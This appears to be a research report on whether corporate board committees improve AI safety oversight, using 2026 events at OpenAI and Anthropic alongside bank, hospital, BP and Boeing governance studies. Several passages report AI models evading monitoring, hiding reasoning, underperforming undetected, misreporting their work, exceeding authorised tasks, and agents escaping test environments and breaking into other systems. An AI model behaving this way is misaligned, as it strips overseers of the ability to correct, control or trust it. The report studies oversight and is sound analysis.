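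OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes the pauses and the restart, and confirms that Astra had reached the Critical level. Neither it nor the announcement of 7 August mentions the committee, any other part of the board, or the person who approved the restart.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, eight days after the reports on the breach came out. Unless the directors had seen drafts, they had little time to apply the findings to the new model. They would also have had to weigh conflicting evidence.

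Some test results supported the release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also built a test based on the breach, to find out whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. A committee would want to know how many tests Astra's result is based on. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

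Other results were less favourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating plans there. When researchers told it to underperform on purpose and hide this, it could escape detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the company probably could not reliably catch such behaviour. These tests were artificial, since researchers instructed the model to deceive, but they still weaken the favourable results because a model that can hide its abilities or intentions can also look safer than it is.

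The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring. It had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Any committee considering the release should have had that caveat beforehand.

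It is unclear whether the committee approved the release. The committee has a right to approve safety decisions, so executives may have obtained its consent without announcing it. They may also have made the decision themselves, as the company's framework allows, while the committee observed and did not object. Press reports sometimes describe the committee as having the final say on releases, but having that power does not show that it used it here. Paul Christiano joined the committee only after Astra's release, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement.

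It is equally hard to tell whether Astra would have come out sooner, or with weaker safeguards, if the committee had not existed. Executives had other reasons for caution, since they had just suffered an embarrassing breach and their own framework required stronger safeguards at the Critical level. The US government also reviewed the model under its voluntary scheme, which can give officials access for up to 30 days. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that the White House has not published the scheme's rules, so outsiders cannot tell what the officials asked for either.

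### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a remark quoted by both Rai and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Rai describes no role for the board in the decision.

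This is the best public evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence of board oversight, because the decision may have gone no further than staff and executives. If so, the internal process worked without directors, as it usually should. Executives may also have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to refuse consent, or because a director had privately told them it would. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

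OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two more models to its range the week before and expected to release others soon. Waiting therefore cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to sell. Withholding a market-leading model when a rival is about to launch would reveal more about how the company weighs safety against revenue.

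According to the same news report, OpenAI paused training of some of its most advanced models after further security concerns. The public account again does not identify who made the decision.

| Step in 2026 | Role of the committee in the public accounts |
|---|---|
| New controls on research systems, July | OpenAI briefed it regularly |
| Investigation of the breach, July and August | It had "oversight", without details |
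| Pause of some work on Astra, 7 August | No mention |
| Two-week pause in some frontier training | No mention |
| Restart of a large training run, 28 August | No mention |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | No mention |
| Late-September halt to some training | No mention |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | No mention |

An innocent explanation for the pattern is that companies rarely announce what a board committee decided, and executives usually present decisions as the company's own. But OpenAI mentioned the committee when it wanted to reassure the public about the breach. It could just as easily have added a sentence to the Astra announcement saying that the committee had reviewed the evidence and consented.

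### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. If Anthropic followed its own rules for changing the policy, the directors approved the change beforehand and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had a chance to comment.

The change needed the board's consent, so the pledge would have survived if the directors had refused. But an approval right is a limited safeguard, because directors can use it to relax a safety rule as well as to defend it. The directors may have had good reasons for relaxing the pledge, since a company that stops alone could lose ground to less careful rivals and have less influence over how the technology develops. People would judge the change as good oversight or a failure depending on whether they accept this argument, although the board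 followed the same procedure either way.

To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know whether any director or trustee objected, what alternatives they considered, and whether they asked for something in return, such as stricter outside review. The directors chosen by the trust became a majority in April, two months after the decision, so it would be useful to know whether the present board would have made the same choice.

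Even less is publicly known about other boards. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed test incidents, but there seems to be no public account of what their directors knew or did about them. The same goes for Alphabet. These boards may have acted in private, or may have heard about the incidents only after management had dealt with them.

### How strong the evidence is

| Claim | Evidence from AI developers | Strength |
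|---|---|---|
| Directors can miss important safety information | Former directors' accounts of 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI's own account of the warnings in 2026 | Fairly strong, though Altman disputes parts of the earlier accounts |
| Formal power over a chief executive may fail in practice | OpenAI in 2023 | Strong for that case, but it is only one |
| A safety committee receives briefings in a crisis | OpenAI's posts in July 2026 | Moderate, since OpenAI is describing itself |
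| A committee has changed a release or a pause | None in public | Unknown |
| Board oversight has prevented harm | None in public | Unknown |

There is better evidence about what directors knew than about how they affected decisions. A former director, an investigator or a journalist may eventually reveal that directors did not know something. But when a committee changes a decision, only a few people know, and all of them have duties of confidentiality. Even the minutes may not show a refusal. If executives sense that the committee will reject a launch date, they can quietly choose another, which the committee then approves unanimously, so a very effective committee could have the same record as one that approves everything.

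Publicity also skews the sample toward OpenAI, which had a public crisis and a breach it could not hide. A board that prevented a similar breach would have had nothing to announce. OpenAI chose what to publish about its committee in 2026, so its account of the briefings, while credible, is incomplete.

More cases alone would not solve this. If each of the six signatories released a major model about every 110 days, the interval Gomez and colleagues estimated, they would together make roughly 20 release decisions a year. Even if their committees changed one decision in ten and disclosed everything, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no change in a given year. Showing that the committees reduce harm would take longer still. If the industry averaged four serious incidents a year, about one year in four would have two or fewer by chance alone, so a single year with half the usual number would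 be weak evidence that the committees had helped.

The Accord makes comparison harder because its deadlines require each company to introduce all the new checks within a few weeks. If safety then improves, nobody will be able to tell which check was responsible.

### Disclosures that would help

A committee's effect on decisions could be measured if management wrote down its proposal before the committee met and the committee then recorded its decision. For a release, the proposal would give the date, version, safeguards and remaining risks. Publishing the proposal and the decision after six months or a year would show how often directors changed a date, added a condition or rejected a proposal, and the delay would protect most commercial secrets. The count should include proposals that management withdrew after sending them to the directors.

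Executives could still adjust a proposal in advance to what they think the committee will accept. The company could capture some of this effect by also recording what the Safety Advisory Group or a similar body recommended earlier. If the number of refusals is published, a committee might refuse something trivial each year to look active, so the reasons for refusals matter as well as the number.

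For each incident, companies could publish the dates when staff first noticed the problem and when the committee first heard of it. These dates would be of almost no use to an attacker or competitor. In the Hugging Face case, one team saw the agents' notes and the unauthorised internet access around 26 May, and the first public evidence that the committee knew dates from 21 July, a gap of up to about 56 days. If the gap shrank from one incident to the next, that would be evidence that directors were getting information sooner.

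Somebody outside the company should check these records. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research offers a model for handling confidential information. thezvi reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove such information but cannot demand removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns from an employee and cannot establish independently, and it may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm. An external auditor could confirm the committee's dates and decisions on the same terms, without publishing the directors' discussions.

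## What other industries show about board oversight and safety

AI developers have disclosed too little to show whether their board committees reduce harm. Banks, hospitals and manufacturers have had such committees for much longer, and many publish losses, treatment records or accidents that researchers can count. But careful companies tend both to set up strong committees and to have fewer disasters, so a correlation between the two does not show that the committees helped. The most useful evidence comes from laws that forced some companies to create a committee when similar companies already had one or did not have to create one.

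### Bank risk committees

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored risk management at 72 listed US bank holding companies for every year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Four of the six items in the score concern the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk across the bank: whether the bank had one, whether that person ranked as an executive officer, whether that person was among the five best-paid executives, and how the pay compared with the chief executive's. For the other two, a bank scored higher if at least one independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance and if the committee met more often than average.

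The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7%. In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, tail risk was about 11% lower at banks that had scored one standard deviation higher beforehand (roughly the typical distance from the average). From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method, which would reduce a 4.7% fall to 4.4% or 4.1%. Higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and larger profits during the crisis.

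These are correlations, although Ellul and Yerramilli worked hard to rule out other explanations, for example by comparing each bank with itself over time. They still think it is very difficult to tell whether strong controls reduce risk or cautious banks choose both strong controls and low risk. In their data, the banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their controls more than others afterwards, so a bank's attitude to risk may be fairly fixed and could explain both. Most of the score describes an executive, so the study is better evidence for a powerful second line than for an active board.

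In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created something closer to an experiment. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a separate risk committee with an independent chair, quarterly meetings, members who understood risk management, and at least one expert. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that had to create a committee with banks that already had one. If committees reduce risk, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to create one. They also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold.

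The study found no effect in either comparison. Its final version covers 2005 to 2018 and includes the requirement that larger banks appoint a chief risk officer. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises the study's 120 variants, which used five measures of risk. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, about as often as would be expected by chance, and rose significantly in 14%.

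The design is stronger than Ellul and Yerramilli's, but it has limitations. The researchers could check whether a committee had an independent chair and met every quarter, but not whether its members understood risk. Banks had to obey many other parts of the Act at the same time, and some might have formed a committee anyway. The comparison around the threshold covers only fairly small banks, with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion.

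The 2019 version found strong evidence that banks became less risky after the Act passed. The committees do not account for the drop in risk, so the Act's other provisions, such as regulators' stress tests, may have contributed more. The end of the financial crisis presumably helped too. Banks also wrote more about risk, using the word an average of 170 times per annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

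The two studies can be reconciled because they made different comparisons. Ellul and Yerramilli defined risk committees so broadly that every bank in their sample had one, so they compared strong arrangements with weak ones. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a committee helps at all. Creating a committee seems to do little by itself. A strong risk officer and experienced, active directors may help, though the evidence for this is weaker. The Accord's target for January 2027 requires only that a committee exist and meet once.

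Earlier research that Balasubramanyan and colleagues review also casts doubt on the value of risk committees. In one study, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board earned better returns for shareholders in 2007 and 2008, but having a risk committee made no difference. Another concluded that the committees financial companies voluntarily set up between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic. A third found that banks used more derivatives after they hired a chief risk officer, and attributed this to moral licensing, the tendency to take more liberties after doing something virtuous. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its executives treated a committee's approval as proof that a model was safe.

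### Audit committees and corrected accounts

The Accord's committee most resembles an audit committee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, required these committees to be independent and to have the power to hire the auditor. Researchers often judge these committees by restatements, in which a company corrects errors in its published accounts.

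In a 2005 article, Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared 159 US companies that had restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with similar companies that had not. They found no link between the independence of the audit committee and restatements, but companies with a financial expert among their independent directors were less likely to restate. In a 2004 study of 88 restating companies and matched companies that had not restated, Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters linked both independence and expertise to fewer restatements. The evidence for expertise is therefore more consistent than the evidence for independence, though neither study can show cause. Expertise also doesn't guarantee good oversight, since a Stanford accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee.

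Financial restatements became far more common after Sarbanes-Oxley. Susan Scholz, in a study for the US Treasury, counted 90 in 1997 and 1,577 in 2006. Companies and auditors were examining financial controls much more closely, so they found more errors. Over the same period, the share involving fraud fell from 29% to 2%, and the total declined after 2006. Likewise, if reported AI incidents rise in the first years of outside audits, the most likely reason may be closer scrutiny.

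Research on cybersecurity has the same problem. Julia Higgs and colleagues reported in 2016 that companies whose boards had a technology committee disclosed more security breaches than others, mainly where the committee was new. Companies that expect attacks may be more likely to form such a committee, or a new committee may prompt staff to report breaches they would previously have kept quiet.

Even a study built around a change in the law can mislead if a few unusual companies account for most of its result. Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein estimated that stock exchange rules on independent directors, introduced after the scandals, cut chief executives' pay by 17% more at companies that had to change their boards than at companies that already complied. Katherine Guthrie and colleagues later showed that two of the 865 companies accounted for about three quarters of this difference.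 The Accord has only six signatories, so one unusual company could easily distort any comparison among them.

### Hospital boards and patients

Hospital boards are a closer comparison because they oversee work that can physically harm people, and many of their members have no medical training. *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010) surveyed more than 700 chairs of US hospital boards. Fewer than half put quality of care among their two highest priorities. The sample included hospitals with particularly good and bad records on 19 recommended practices for treating three conditions, so the researchers could compare the boards of the two groups.

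According to the American Hospital Association's *Governing for Quality in a 'No-Outcome, No-Income' World* (2010), 91% of boards at high-performing hospitals regularly reviewed a dashboard of quality measures, compared with 62% at low-performing ones. HealthLeaders Media reported that 60% of boards at the high performers prioritized quality when evaluating the chief executive, compared with 30% at the low performers. Boards at high-performing hospitals were also more likely to discuss quality at every meeting, spend at least a fifth of their time on it and have a quality committee.

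The survey cannot show whether board oversight led to good results or followed from them. A hospital with good results has more favorable data to show its directors, and a wealthy one can afford both better care and better data. The survey also relied on chairs' descriptions of their own boards. Chairs at low-performing hospitals tended to overrate their hospitals' care, so they presumably saw little need to press for improvements.

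Jha later put similar questions to the chairs of English hospital boards, and 132 of 171 replied. They knew more about quality of care than the Americans and spent more time on it, but the link between a board's attention to quality and its hospital's results was generally weaker. Like the Americans, they greatly overestimated their hospitals' performance. If directors with years of published outcome data can misjudge performance this badly, directors of an AI developer should be wary of their own impression that safety is going well.

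A hospital board can affect patient care only through the people who provide it. Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, examined one possible route, through the managers of clinical departments. The sample was 103 hospitals in the United States and England, according to Healthcare Finance News. Hospitals with better management provided better care, and hospitals with better boards had better management. On a scale of 1 to 5, management scored 2.98 at hospitals whose boards were above the median and 2.70 at the rest, according to Relias Media. A board score one standard deviation higher was associated with a management score about 0.3 standard deviations higher. If this is a simple correlation, differences in board scores account for about 9% of the variation in management scores.

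A survey of this kind cannot prove that boards affect quality, because a good chief executive could improve both the management and the information the board receives. Relias Media nevertheless told its readers that the effect had now been "proven and quantified". Tsai himself told Boivin (2015), in *Active Hospital Boards Linked to Better Clinical Outcomes*, that it was unclear exactly how boards affect clinical performance.

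*Do hospital boards matter for better safer patient care* (2017) is useful because it covers safety outcomes as well as processes. In the study, 334 board members at 95 English hospitals rated their own boards' competence. At hospitals with higher ratings, staff had more confidence in how the hospital handled safety problems and felt safer reporting errors and near misses. But the ratings had no consistent relationship with safety outcomes. If a board can produce this effect on staff, it would still be valuable at an AI developer, since the early warnings at OpenAI in 2026 apparently never reached the directors.

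Research on hospital management and patient safety is thin. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (Parand, Dopson and colleagues, 2014) screened more than 15,000 articles and found only 19 that met its criteria. It lists a board quality committee among the features associated with better care, but most of the studies relied on managers' own perceptions, and few measured outcomes objectively.

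A charity and a trust choose directors at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a study of non-profit hospitals is relevant to this arrangement. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) compared non-profit hospital systems with similar for-profit ones. The non-profit boards averaged 19.8 members, compared with 9.0, and their independent directors had less experience of healthcare or finance and were usually unpaid. Although the non-profits exist to serve patients, their chief executives' pay rose with profits and was unrelated to service quality or the amount of charity care. Lewellen and colleagues stress that this does not mean patients are worse off. But it suggests that directors without a financial stake will not necessarily reward executives for pursuing the mission, perhaps because profit is much easier to measure.

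### BP from Texas City to Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The blast killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers near the unit and injured about 180 other people.

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. The resulting panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, reported on BP's five US refineries in January 2007. It found that BP had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refineries were safe. That rate mostly reflects accidents such as falls and cuts. It can stay low for years while corrosion thins a refinery's pipes, so it is a poor measure of process safety,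 which means the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

The panel wanted BP's board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years, who would report to it annually on whether the company was carrying out the panel's recommendations. BP chose Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had served on the panel. He reported to the board's committee on safety, ethics and the environment. Few AI developers have an arrangement as good as this one, in which the monitor knew the industry, had a published list of criteria, could return each year and did not depend on refinery managers to pass on his conclusions.

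Even so, the refineries' safety results were mixed. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator proposed fining BP $87 million, a record at the time, largely because it had not corrected hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP contested the findings but paid $50.6 million the following year to settle that part of the case. The refineries had no further explosion on the scale of 2005 during Wilson's term, but such explosions are rare, so this is weak evidence that his work helped.

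On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean, and ignited. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP's supervisors and the rig's crew had misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. Managers from both companies were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss a day's work. Five years after the Texas City refinery explosion, people were still judging safety by injury rates, which don't measure the risk of a major accident.

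Wilson had no authority to examine drilling, but the board committee he reported to oversaw safety across all of BP. Its members could have asked whether the panel's criticisms also applied to offshore wells, and whether they needed a second expert to find out. BP did not appoint a drilling expert until 2012. By then it had also created a central safety division whose staff could intervene in operations.

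AI developers could easily repeat this mistake. If the most dangerous work takes place in training and internal tests, where the break-ins of 2026 began, an auditor who examines only released models is in Wilson's position. The directors may then read excellent reports about one part of the company and feel reassured about all of it.

### Boeing's safety committee and the door plug

In April 2019, a month after the second crash of a 737 MAX, Boeing's board set up a temporary committee to review how the company designed and built aircraft. Later that year, on the committee's advice, the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Its first chair, Edmund Giambastiani, was a retired admiral who had commanded a nuclear submarine. Boeing also brought its safety staff together in one organisation with a reporting line to the permanent committee. In a 2021 settlement of a shareholder lawsuit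 over the board's oversight, Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety and to provide an ombudsman for certain employees to raise concerns with.

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was minutes out of Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board when a panel blew out of its side. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that all four bolts that should have held the plug in place had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier could repair rivets. Boeing's rules required a record whenever workers removed a part, but nobody made one, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts had gone back.

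In 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. They also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration, whose inspections and audits had not dealt with Boeing's repeated breaches of its own rules on recording removed parts. A good audit could have presented this pattern to directors as an open finding. The case resembles the invented example of the 34 agent sessions without a record, because a missing record seems like a minor administrative fault until the work it should have documented goes wrong.

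Unlike BP's independent expert, Boeing's committee had the right scope, because its charter covered manufacturing as well as design. There is no public account of what its members knew about the missing records. A few weeks after the blowout, an expert panel published a review of Boeing's safety culture that Congress had ordered, based mostly on work done before the accident. The panel found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the workforce, and some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. If executives have too favourable a picture of safety, even an honest briefing will mislead the committee.

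The committee may have prevented other accidents, and five years is a short time to change a company of about 170,000 people, so the blowout does not prove that the committee was useless. But the firmest restriction after the blowout came from the regulator, which stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production until it was satisfied with the company's quality control.

### The conditions that seem to matter

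An older nuclear case ended better. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut its Peach Bottom plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had founded after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect its own plants, then sent the company's board a report that severely criticized management. In early 1988 the president resigned and the chairman retired, and the plant restarted the next year. Besides the report, the directors had a financial reason to act, since the plant would earn nothing until the regulator agreed to reopen it.

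This is only one case, and directors might have acted on the report anyway. Still, the case combined several conditions that were missing or incomplete at BP and Boeing.

| Condition | Evidence from older industries | Position of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| The review covers the most dangerous work | BP's expert could not examine drilling | Partly met. OpenAI's committee oversees development as well as release, but the Accord sets no minimum scope for audits |
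| The measures track severe harm | Injury rates misled BP twice | Mostly unmet. Developers choose many of their own tests and thresholds |
| A regulator can stop the work | The shutdown at Peach Bottom put pressure on the board | Mostly unmet in the United States, where early government testing is voluntary |
| Directors have time and expertise | Financial experts went with fewer restatements, and better hospitals had boards that spent more time on quality | Varies. OpenAI's committee includes two AI researchers, while Anthropic's had two generalists in October 2026 |

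Scope is the easiest condition to meet, since a board can extend an audit to training and internal use by changing a contract. Finding enough meeting time is harder. The bank risk committees in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample met about five times a year. At that rate, a developer that releases a major model about every 110 days would have one or two committee meetings per model, with incidents, audits and old findings also on the agenda.

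A regulator matters partly because it makes safety decisions less risky for directors. If they delay a model on their own initiative, a rival may take the customers, but they lose nothing by insisting on a repair that a regulator requires before release. State attorneys general have some of this power over OpenAI through its non-profit parent, but they may lack the staff to use it. Lewellen and colleagues cite a 2004 count in which more than half of the states' offices had fewer than four people overseeing all the state's non-profits. Regulators can also fail, as the aviation authority did with Boeing's records, so a board should not treat a regulator's lack of objection as a clean audit.

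### Outcome data and settled standards

The comparison with older industries is weakest on measurement. Banks have losses that accountants can count, and hospitals treat enough patients to compare infection and death rates. Both also have standards that predate any particular dispute. Jha and Epstein, for example, could sort hospitals into good and bad performers based on treatments that doctors already agreed on. Nobody can yet sort frontier developers this way. Their most serious potential harms, such as a model helping someone cause an epidemic, may never have happened, so a committee cannot tell from the absence of deaths whether it has been careful enough.

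Frontier models also change faster than banks or hospitals. Balasubramanyan and colleagues had several years of data from before and after the banks formed their committees. An AI developer would replace its models many times in a comparable period, so researchers could not easily separate the committee's effect from that of the new models.

AI developers have one advantage over refineries, which is that they can put a model through thousands of simulated attacks before release and keep a complete log of what it did. The results are only as good as the tests, but BP's directors had no equivalent because a refinery cannot repeatedly rehearse an explosion.

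The oil and chemical industries also found a way to track the risk of rare disasters. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the Chemical Safety Board asked for common indicators of process safety, and the American Petroleum Institute published a standard in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The standard sorts events into four tiers, from most to least serious: major leaks, smaller leaks, occasions when a safety system had to activate, and lapses in routine practice such as overdue inspections. The lower tiers contain many more events, so a company can see a trend before a fatal accident.

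A developer could build a similar scale for its agents. The top tier would cover break-ins at other organisations, and the second would cover escapes from a test environment that did no damage outside it. The third would cover attempts that a monitor stopped, and the fourth would cover missing session records and overdue repairs. On this scale, OpenAI's agents reached the second tier almost seven weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.
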